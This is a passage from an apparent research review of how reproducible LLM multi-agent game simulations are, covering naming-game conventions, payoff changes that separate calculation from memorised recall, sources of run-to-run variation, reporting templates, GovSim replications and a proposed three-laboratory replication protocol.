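Results may be stable because the model memorised the experiment in training. Researchers disagree about whether this explains results in the naming game, in which randomly paired agents gain points by picking the same name. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) used 24 copies of a model and a list of ten letters as names. The agents saw their last five meetings, but the prompt described only two players and never mentioned a group. With three of the four models, the whole population had settled on one letter by round 15. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

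Barrie and Törnberg object that this outcome can't show whether the agents developed a convention or repeated what they had read about such games, since the data would look the same either way. In their view, disguising the letters would not help because the structure of the game would still be recognisable. A completely new game would help, but researchers who want to simulate people would also need to be able to learn something interesting about human behaviour from it. Researchers who study the AI agents themselves would only need the game to be new.

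In their reply, Flint Ashery and colleagues argue that the strategy the models recall would have prevented agreement. When they asked the models about the game, every model's answer described playing against a single partner. The standard advice for that game is to keep the first letter that works. If all agents did so, different pairs would keep different letters and the group would never agree. They also point out that planted agents who always used another letter could overturn an established one, which should not happen if models stick to a winning choice.

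The experiment's data support this reply. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, Llama 3.1 70B agents whose first meeting was a match kept their letter 99.4% of the time, and those whose first meeting was a mismatch switched 97.3% of the time. A model could easily have learned this rule from its training data. But if agents always followed it, the group could never agree. When a Q agent meets an M agent, they swap letters, so the number of agents using each letter stays the same. To agree, agents have to consider more than their latest meeting.

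The same data may explain how groups come to favour some names when agents tested alone do not. Agents that had tried M and then Q without a match went back to M 84.8% of the time, while those that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. This asymmetry may well come from training, but it is not a memory of how the experiment ends. The reply is therefore a convincing argument that the agents are not following a memorised script for the whole group, but it cannot exclude the influence of learned habits and preferences.

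### The control that overturned an explanation

SILICA's version of the naming game at first seemed to support Barrie and Törnberg. It records a convention once 95% of the last 50 meetings are matches. Six models reached this point after 50 meetings, the earliest possible. The full records, which Bin Tareaf kept for five of these models, show a match in each of the first 20 meetings, always on the first name in the list. Two agents choosing at random from ten names would match one time in ten. Bin Tareaf initially concluded that the agents were retrieving an answer rather than negotiating one.

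The transcripts then suggested another explanation. All the agents had seen the names in the same order, and the harness had replaced unreadable replies with the first name. Bin Tareaf ran a control in which each agent saw the names in its own random order and unreadable replies were replaced with a random name. The five models still agreed, but needed 75 to 129 meetings. Gemma 2 needed 250, up from 130. Qwen2.5-7B agreed in only two of three runs and took 14 to 24 times as long as before. The control showed that the agents could negotiate, though they had not needed to when their lists were identical.

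Even with shuffled lists, the models settled on the same name as before, so they shared a preference for the name itself. That name was probably A, which the distilled R1 model chose when the order was fixed. Flint Ashery and colleagues had found that models overwhelmingly pick A when they can choose any letter of the alphabet. Their ten-letter list left out A, and they shuffled the letters for every agent at every meeting. SILICA's first version lacked a safeguard that this earlier experiment had. In any game where agents succeed by making the same choice, a shared preference can look like cooperation.

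### Changing the payoffs to separate calculation from recall

Shuffling removes a cue, but it does not test whether agents respond to their incentives. To test this, SILICA changes the payoffs so that the familiar answer is no longer the best one. The ultimatum game is a good candidate for this change. Flint Ashery and colleagues mention informal tests from early 2024 in which most models said they based their choices in this game on the published literature.

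In an ultimatum game over 100 points, a responder that cares only about points should accept any positive offer, but people often reject offers below about 33. In SILICA's altered version, the responder receives 40 points for rejecting, so a responder that cares only about points should reject any offer below 40. Only offers between about 33 and 40 can distinguish a responder that maximises its points from one that copies people, because the one that copies people would usually accept them.

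| Offer | Best reply when rejecting pays 40 | Reply that copies people |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 25 or 30 | Reject | Reject |
| 33 or 37 | Reject | Accept |
| 40 | Either | Accept |
| 45 or 50 | Accept | Accept |

In the original design, a copy of the same model made the offers, and seven of nine models never received an offer in the informative range. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every model a fixed schedule of the nine offers in the table, with twenty games for each offer in both versions of the game. The rejection rates show the threshold at which each model switches from rejecting to accepting.

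| Threshold when rejecting starts to pay 40 | Models |
|---|---|
| Rejects offers up to 37 and accepts from 40, as the payoffs require | 1 |
| Rises (from 25 to 33, and from 33 to 40) | 2 |
| Falls (from 33 to 10, and from 50 to 45) | 2 |
| Does not move | 3 |
| Appears for the first time, at 30 | 1 |
| Does not exist | 3 |

The distilled R1, in the first row, is the only model trained in reasoning. Qwen3-32B's threshold, which appeared at 30, is the clearest sign of recall. The model accepted 33 and 37 points when it could have had 40, as a player copying people would. Bin Tareaf may underrate Qwen2.5-7B, whose threshold rose from 33 to 40. If that threshold means the model also rejects offers of 40, it loses no points by doing so, because accepting and rejecting earn the same number.

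A single score would hide these differences. A responder that copies people acts as the payoffs require at seven of the nine offers, or 78%, which would exceed SILICA's 70% cut-off for "follows payoffs". This is a good reason to report thresholds. Failing the test does not prove recall either. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, including 10 points when it could have had 40, so it was neither calculating nor copying people.

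Changing the payoffs of a repeated game can also reveal whether a model is recalling the standard version. When SILICA made cooperation the best choice in every round of the prisoner's dilemma, Qwen3-32B always cooperated in rounds 1 to 9 but defected in 32% of final rounds. Defecting in the final round is a familiar pattern in the standard game, but under the changed payoffs it could only lose the model points.

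The laboratory with the four-agent public goods game could run the same check by raising the multiplier from 1.6 to 4.8. Each point contributed would then return 1.2 points to the contributor, so an agent would earn the most by contributing everything, whatever the others did. If contributions still fell in round ten, the agents would be either repeating a familiar pattern or misreading the payoffs. Asking separate copies of the agents which choice earns more would help distinguish between these explanations.

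## What another laboratory needs to repeat a study

A second laboratory can check a published cooperation rate by recalculating it from the original logs, rerunning the original code, writing its own code from the published description, or trying the same game with another model. Researchers call all of these replication, but each tests something different.

### Four ways to repeat a study

| Test | What the second laboratory uses | What success shows | What remains open |
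|---|---|---|---|
| Reanalysis | Original logs | The published figures follow from the recorded play | Whether new runs would turn out the same |
| Rerun | Original code, same model | The result was not a fluke of one set of runs | Whether the code does what the paper describes |
| Reimplementation | Written description, same model | The description is sufficient, and the result does not depend on a quirk of the code | Whether other models behave this way |
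| New model | Original or rewritten code, different model | The result extends beyond the original model | How far it extends |

Only a reanalysis should match the published figures exactly. It can check the game's results as well as the calculations based on them if the harness keeps the rules of the game separate from the models. *MicroVerse* (2026) describes a simulated world built this way. The same actions and random seed always produce the same changes in the world, although the models' replies vary. A second laboratory could likewise feed the logged contributions from a public goods game back into the harness and confirm that it awards the same points.

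Rerunning a study's original code repeats any mistakes in it. In Bin Tareaf's first naming game, agents agreed immediately, partly because they all saw the names in the same order. Rerunning that code would have produced the same result, but a team writing its own version might have shuffled the names and found that agents took longer to agree.

A result that doesn't appear with a new model may still be true of the original one. The failure is hardest to interpret when a laboratory changes both the code and the model, because either change could be the cause.

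### Sources of difference and their measured sizes

Two runs can differ even if researchers fix the random seed in their own software, because a language model normally draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random. *Habitats* (2026), a study of evolving agent objectives, fixed the seeds in its own software but sent none to the hosted Gemini model, and it warns that full runs may not be exactly reproducible.

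Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation in agents that repair software. They ran each of twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature (the setting that controls randomness) ten times on the same 500 tasks. The best and worst runs of a combination differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. Runs still varied at a temperature of zero, even though a model then always picks the most likely token. With the simpler harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero, so a laboratory that chooses zero to make its study repeatable may end up studying a less capable agent.

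Some of the remaining variation comes from the server. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A server processes many users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of addition inside the model. A reply can therefore depend on how busy the server is, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains.

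The company gave Qwen3-235B the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". With software that keeps the order of addition fixed whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were the same. In a separate speed test, an improved version of this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally takes 26.

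Hardware matters for the same reason. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of graphics card, number of cards and batch size. The table shows the standard deviation, in percentage points, of accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems across these combinations. BF16 and FP16 are 16-bit number formats, with BF16 the less precise of the two, and FP32 is a 32-bit format.

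| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The two DeepSeek models reason at length before answering, so an early rounding difference has more time to change the result. On another mathematics benchmark, MATH500, the standard deviations in BF16 were much smaller, between 0.8 and 1.6 points.

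Providers can also change a model without announcing it. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model described in compliance documents may then differ from the one users get. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) every hour for more than four months. They sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, including some that served open-weight models. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, but any of these can affect a repeat study.

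Chauvin and colleagues found between 0.8 and 2.2 changes per endpoint per year at six of the providers. If an endpoint changes at random about once a year and two laboratories run the same study three months apart, there is a 22% chance that the endpoint changed in between.

Once a provider withdraws a model, outside laboratories can no longer rerun the study on it. They can still try another model or reanalyse the original logs, so the laboratory that runs the study should save complete logs while the model is available.

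The harness produced the largest difference in these studies. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks with one harness and 34.9% with another. In *MicroVerse*, the same agents might also do less in a laboratory with a slower connection, because an agent that misses its deadline waits for that turn.

Repeating measurements within one run does not remove variation that affects the whole run. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) reports eight runs of an automated search on 120 tasks, all with the same random seed and starting samples. The scores ranged from 63.3 to 68.3, and 23 tasks had different scores in different runs. Most of the variation was a shift shared by everything in a run, with a standard deviation of 1.63 tasks. Three repetitions within a run gave a standard error of 1.71, and more repetitions could not have reduced it below 1.63. Similarly, if a laboratory's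 equipment or provider shifts all its results in the same way, more runs in that laboratory will not remove the shift.

These sizes come from software, mathematics and search tasks, so they are not estimates for cooperation rates. Differences may be larger in a population, because one altered reply changes what the other agents read and respond to.

### Open weights or a hosted model?

A laboratory that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can control most of these differences.

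| Source of difference | Open weights on own machines | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The laboratory can fix the seed | The provider may not accept a seed |
| Batching | Software can keep the order of addition fixed | Depends on other users' traffic |
| Precision | The laboratory chooses and reports it | The provider chooses it |
| Silent updates | A checksum confirms that the weights are the same | A one-token test can detect many changes |
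| Withdrawal | The laboratory keeps a copy | Nobody outside can rerun the study |
| Harness | The laboratories must share the exact version | The laboratories must share the exact version |

The one-token test costs about $0.14 per year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices, but it needs the model's token probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through the gateway OpenRouter returned these probabilities.

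Open weights help less if the model is too large for the laboratory's machines. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, had to use DeepSeek's hosted service for DeepSeek-V3, although its weights are public. Hosted models are also unavoidable in studies of how the agents that companies deploy behave. It is best to run both a hosted model and a small open one, with the open model as a reference. If two laboratories get the same results with the open model but different results with the hosted one, the provider is the most likely cause.

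### What a written description has to contain

Researchers who simulate rule-based agents have long used a reporting template called ODD, in which they state each agent's rules precisely enough for others to rebuild the agent. An agent that runs on a language model has no such rules, so *ODD+LLM* adds five blocks to the template to describe the model and its harness. The right-hand column shows how a laboratory might fill in these blocks for the four-agent public goods game.

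| Block | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A. Architecture | Memory, tools, decision procedure and communication | Agents see all earlier contributions; no tools or messages |
| B. Identity | Persona, its exact wording and whether it changes | No persona; prompts differ only in the player's number |
| C. Model settings | Version, provider, access dates, temperature and precision | One record for the agents' model and one for any judge model |
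| D. Behaviour | How state becomes a prompt and a reply becomes an action | History as a table, newest round first; three retries, then the run stops |
| E. Validation | Number of runs, variance, controls and comparisons | 30 runs, with variance calculated between runs |

Block D, the core of the protocol, has 15 entries for each place where the program calls a model. The first ones record what information goes into the call and what type of answer should come out. The next ones describe the prompt, including its fixed text, the order of its parts and what the harness drops when the history gets too long. Others cover the parser, retries, what happens after a final failure, what the other agents then see, and how often failures occurred. The last gives the version of any outside software that handles these steps.

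*ODD+LLM* reviews 28 papers from 2023 to 2026 to find out how much researchers already report. For each entry, the reviewer asked whether someone with only the paper and its linked materials could determine the setting without guessing. In 77% of cases (236 of 306), these sources did not fully determine how prompts were built and replies parsed. The share was 62% for prompts and 96% for the handling of replies. No paper fully specified its main model call, and 93% did not report how often parsing failed. The papers left an average of 25 choices open. Piatti and colleagues' GovSim study left 20 open, and Li and Shirado's comparison of reasoning models left 14.

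The 77% figure includes partly specified details and rests on one person's judgement. It may also overstate the problem, because *ODD+LLM* treats the handling of unreadable replies in Flint Ashery and colleagues' naming game as an open question, although the published code should show how that study handled them.

### One overlooked instruction

To show why such details matter, *ODD+LLM* rebuilds the two-letter version of that naming game, in which 24 agents try to agree on Q or M. The baseline followed the best reading of the original paper. Seven variants each changed one detail, such as the format of the memory or the way agents were paired. Each version had 20 runs.

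The original prompt asks the model to act as an outside observer and predict what Player 1 will choose. This is easy to miss because most people would write "You are playing a game". With the observer wording, 35% of runs settled on M (95% confidence interval 18% to 57%). When the prompt addressed the model as a player, every run settled on M (95% confidence interval 84% to 100%), and agreement took about 5 rounds instead of 16. In the other six variants, between 30% and 55% of runs settled on M, but 20 runs are too few to tell these results apart from those of the original prompt.

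The rebuild used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not one of the original models, and set the temperature to 0.7 instead of 0.5. It also allowed replies of up to 1,024 tokens instead of 6, so agents could reason before they chose. The jump from 0.35 to 1.00 shows that the rebuilt game is sensitive to the wording, but not that the original game was. The original paper does state the instruction, so this is not a case of a vague paper misleading a careful reader.

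Testing agents one at a time would not have predicted the outcome. When single agents addressed as players received a history in which both letters had failed, they tended to choose Q, yet all 20 populations settled on M. With no history, these agents chose M about 59% of the time. That small initial preference may have decided the outcome, since the populations agreed so quickly.

### A shared configuration format

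Even with a complete description of a study, another laboratory can need weeks of programming to repeat it. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common structure for the software. EASE stands for environment, agents, simulation engine and evaluation. In a public goods game, the environment would hold the fund and control what each agent sees, the engine would determine when each agent moves, and the evaluation would calculate the cooperation rate.

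Their software, SiliSocS, reads all these choices from text files. Each run saves its final configuration, random seeds, event log and results. A study file links the runs to the question, hypotheses and predictions they were meant to test, and records any follow-up hypotheses. Another laboratory can then change one component while keeping the rest the same.

The case studies concern simulated social media rather than cooperation, but they show that two laboratories could reach different conclusions because a single component of their setups differed. In one study, agents saw either the latest posts or posts chosen by a recommendation algorithm. With a limit of 12 actions per turn, none of the algorithms significantly changed the number of actions agents took, because agents nearly reached the limit in every condition. With a limit of 20, agents took significantly more actions with one of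 the algorithms (16.9) than without it (15.6).

Another case study compared ways of measuring variety in agents' posts. More detailed personas hardly changed the variety of words but widened the range of opinions, so the conclusion about whether they increased variety depended on the measure.

The third was a reimplementation of *Decoding Echo Chambers*, a 2025 simulation by Chenxi Wang and colleagues in which agents exchange opinions on a network. The table shows the changes over a run, with the published figure first and the reimplementation's second.

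| Network | Polarisation | Disagreement between neighbours | Correlation between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-free (a few agents have many contacts) | +0.584, +0.590 | −0.471, −0.362 | +0.670, +0.579 |
| Small-world (mostly local contacts) | +0.584, +0.520 | −0.185, +0.023 | +0.400, +0.296 |
| Random | +0.936, +0.460 | +0.164, +0.048 | +0.486, +0.353 |

Sarangi and colleagues call their rebuild a qualitative reproduction. That description fits the scale-free network, but in the small-world network disagreement did not fall as it had in the original paper, and in the random network polarisation rose only half as much. The size of these differences is hard to judge because the original paper doesn't report variation between runs and the rebuild averages five runs. Sarangi and colleagues also reran the original code and got results that differed from the published ones, so rewriting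 the code is probably not the only cause.

Replacing GPT-4o-mini with Qwen3.5-4B had a larger effect. In a version of the simulation with a Twitter-like platform, the final correlation between neighbours fell from 0.41 to −0.11, so the local clustering of opinions disappeared. A shared format makes such a test easy to run but doesn't ensure that the result generalises.

### Three repeats of GovSim

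GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a fishery, is one of the few multi-agent cooperation studies that several teams have repeated. Curvo and colleagues started from the original code, but its setup files did not work until they contacted Piatti and colleagues, who repaired them. Curvo's team retested eight of the original models, in the fishery only, with three runs per condition.

GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o sustained the fishery for all 12 months, while the other six models exhausted it within two. Curvo and colleagues report that all eight outcomes match the original results. They also confirmed that most of the weaker models last longer if the prompt includes a sentence about what happens when everyone takes more than a stated amount. Piatti and colleagues call this universalization. The table shows average survival in months for some of these models and two new ones. In the last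 column, agents had to remove household trash instead of catching fish, but the mathematics was the same.

| Model | Fishery | Fishery with added sentence | Trash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini (new) | 1.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (new) | 1.0 | 7.7 | 12.0 |

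Of the 11 models that played both versions, 3 always survived in the fishery version and 8 in the trash version. The original claim that only the largest models cooperate sustainably therefore held in the fishery version but not when the story was about trash.

Surviving all three of only three runs is compatible with a true survival rate as low as about 30%. Model names also add some uncertainty. Piatti and colleagues' averages include a model called GPT-4 that survived in 1 of 15 runs across three scenarios, while Curvo and colleagues' GPT-4-turbo survived every time with perfect efficiency. These may be different versions, but only exact version numbers could show whether they are.

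The repeat is also inconsistent in two places. Its text describes Qwen2.5-7B as doing worse with the added sentence, but its table shows survival rising from 1.0 to 7.7 months. It reports five runs for each new experiment, but also a survival rate of 0.3, which fits one success in three runs and is impossible with five. A reanalysis of the logs would resolve both.

Two other teams obtained partly different results. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) largely reproduced the original findings, including the advantage of larger models. It also found that models trained to reason did better than general models of similar size. Early reasoning models, by contrast, cooperated little in one-shot games, perhaps because foresight helps more when a resource has to last.

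Silverio et al. (2026), in *Reproducibility Study*, tested newer small models and found that some could sustain the resource, including a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The claim about size was therefore true of 2024 models but is not a general rule. They also confirmed that the universalization prompt helps, but attributed most of the gain to the numbers it contains. Besides appealing to a principle, the prompt gives agents the amount they can take without shrinking the stock, which they would otherwise have to calculate.

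Garcia et al. (2025) repeated a negotiation benchmark in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness"* and found that a single agent could often do about as well as several agents negotiating. A good score on that benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the agents' communication helped.

The GovSim repeats were separate projects with different models and extensions. They were not a planned exercise in which several laboratories agree on what counts as the same result and then run the same package.

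### A protocol for three laboratories

Such an exercise would be affordable for the four-agent public goods game. Laboratory A has published a baseline, and laboratories B and C want to test it. They could proceed as follows:

1. A freezes a package with the code, the version of every library, the prompts, the parser, the analysis script and complete logs. B and C recalculate the published figures and replay the logged actions. Both checks must match exactly.
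2. The three register their measures and margin before any new runs. The main measure is the average contribution as a share of the endowment. They also compare individual payoffs, the number of times a contributor falls below 10 points, and the course of contributions over the rounds.
3. Each laboratory runs the package 30 times on a hosted model and 30 times on a small open-weight model, alternating between the two over the same two weeks.
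4. A researcher at C who has not seen the code writes a new version from the description and runs it 30 times on the open model.
5. All three repeat the game with a newer model, with no requirement that the results match the original ones.

Steps 3 and 4 need 210 runs. At 40 decisions per run, that is 8,400 model calls, about a quarter as many as in *ODD+LLM*'s simulations.

The laboratories need to compare several measures because their results can agree on one and differ on another. When Curvo and colleagues translated the fishery's instructions into Japanese, DeepSeek-V3's survival time stayed at 12 months, but its efficiency fell from 99.5% to 71.5%.

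Two laboratories agree if their results pass an equivalence test, with a margin that should reflect how they will use the baseline. For example, if they want to test safeguards that should raise contributions by at least 20 percentage points, they would set the margin at 10 points, because such a safeguard would still look useful if the baseline were off by that much.

With 30 runs per laboratory and a standard deviation of 10 points between runs, the 90% interval for the difference between two laboratories extends 4.3 points either way, as it did for rewordings, so their observed averages can differ by up to 5.7 points and still pass. If the laboratories' true averages are the same, all three pairs pass about 93% of the time with 30 runs each, but only about 70% of the time with 20.

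Suppose A, B and C find average contributions of 42%, 45% and 48% on the hosted model.

| Pair | Difference | 90% interval | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | −1.3 to 7.3 | Yes |
| B and C | 3 | −1.3 to 7.3 | Yes |
| A and C | 6 | 1.7 to 10.3 | No |

The laboratories have not shown that A and C agree. To see how much of the spread is more than chance, they can estimate the variance between laboratories:

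variance between laboratories = variance of the laboratory averages − variance between runs / runs per laboratory

The variance of 42, 45 and 48 is 9. Chance variation between runs accounts for 3.3 of this (100/30), and the remaining 5.7 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4 points between laboratories.

Three laboratories are too few to estimate this spread well. Even the standard deviation of the averages, which is 3 points here, has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 19 points. The exercise can therefore show whether these three laboratories agree, but it gives little information about how far a fourth might differ. Estimating that would take more laboratories rather than more runs in each.

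The results from the open-weight model help locate the cause. If A and C differ by 6 points on this model too, they should compare their hardware, number formats and library versions. If they agree on it, they should check whether the provider gave them both the same hosted model. If C's rewritten version and the frozen package produce different results on the open model, the description probably left out something that affects the agents' behaviour, or C's researcher missed something in it.
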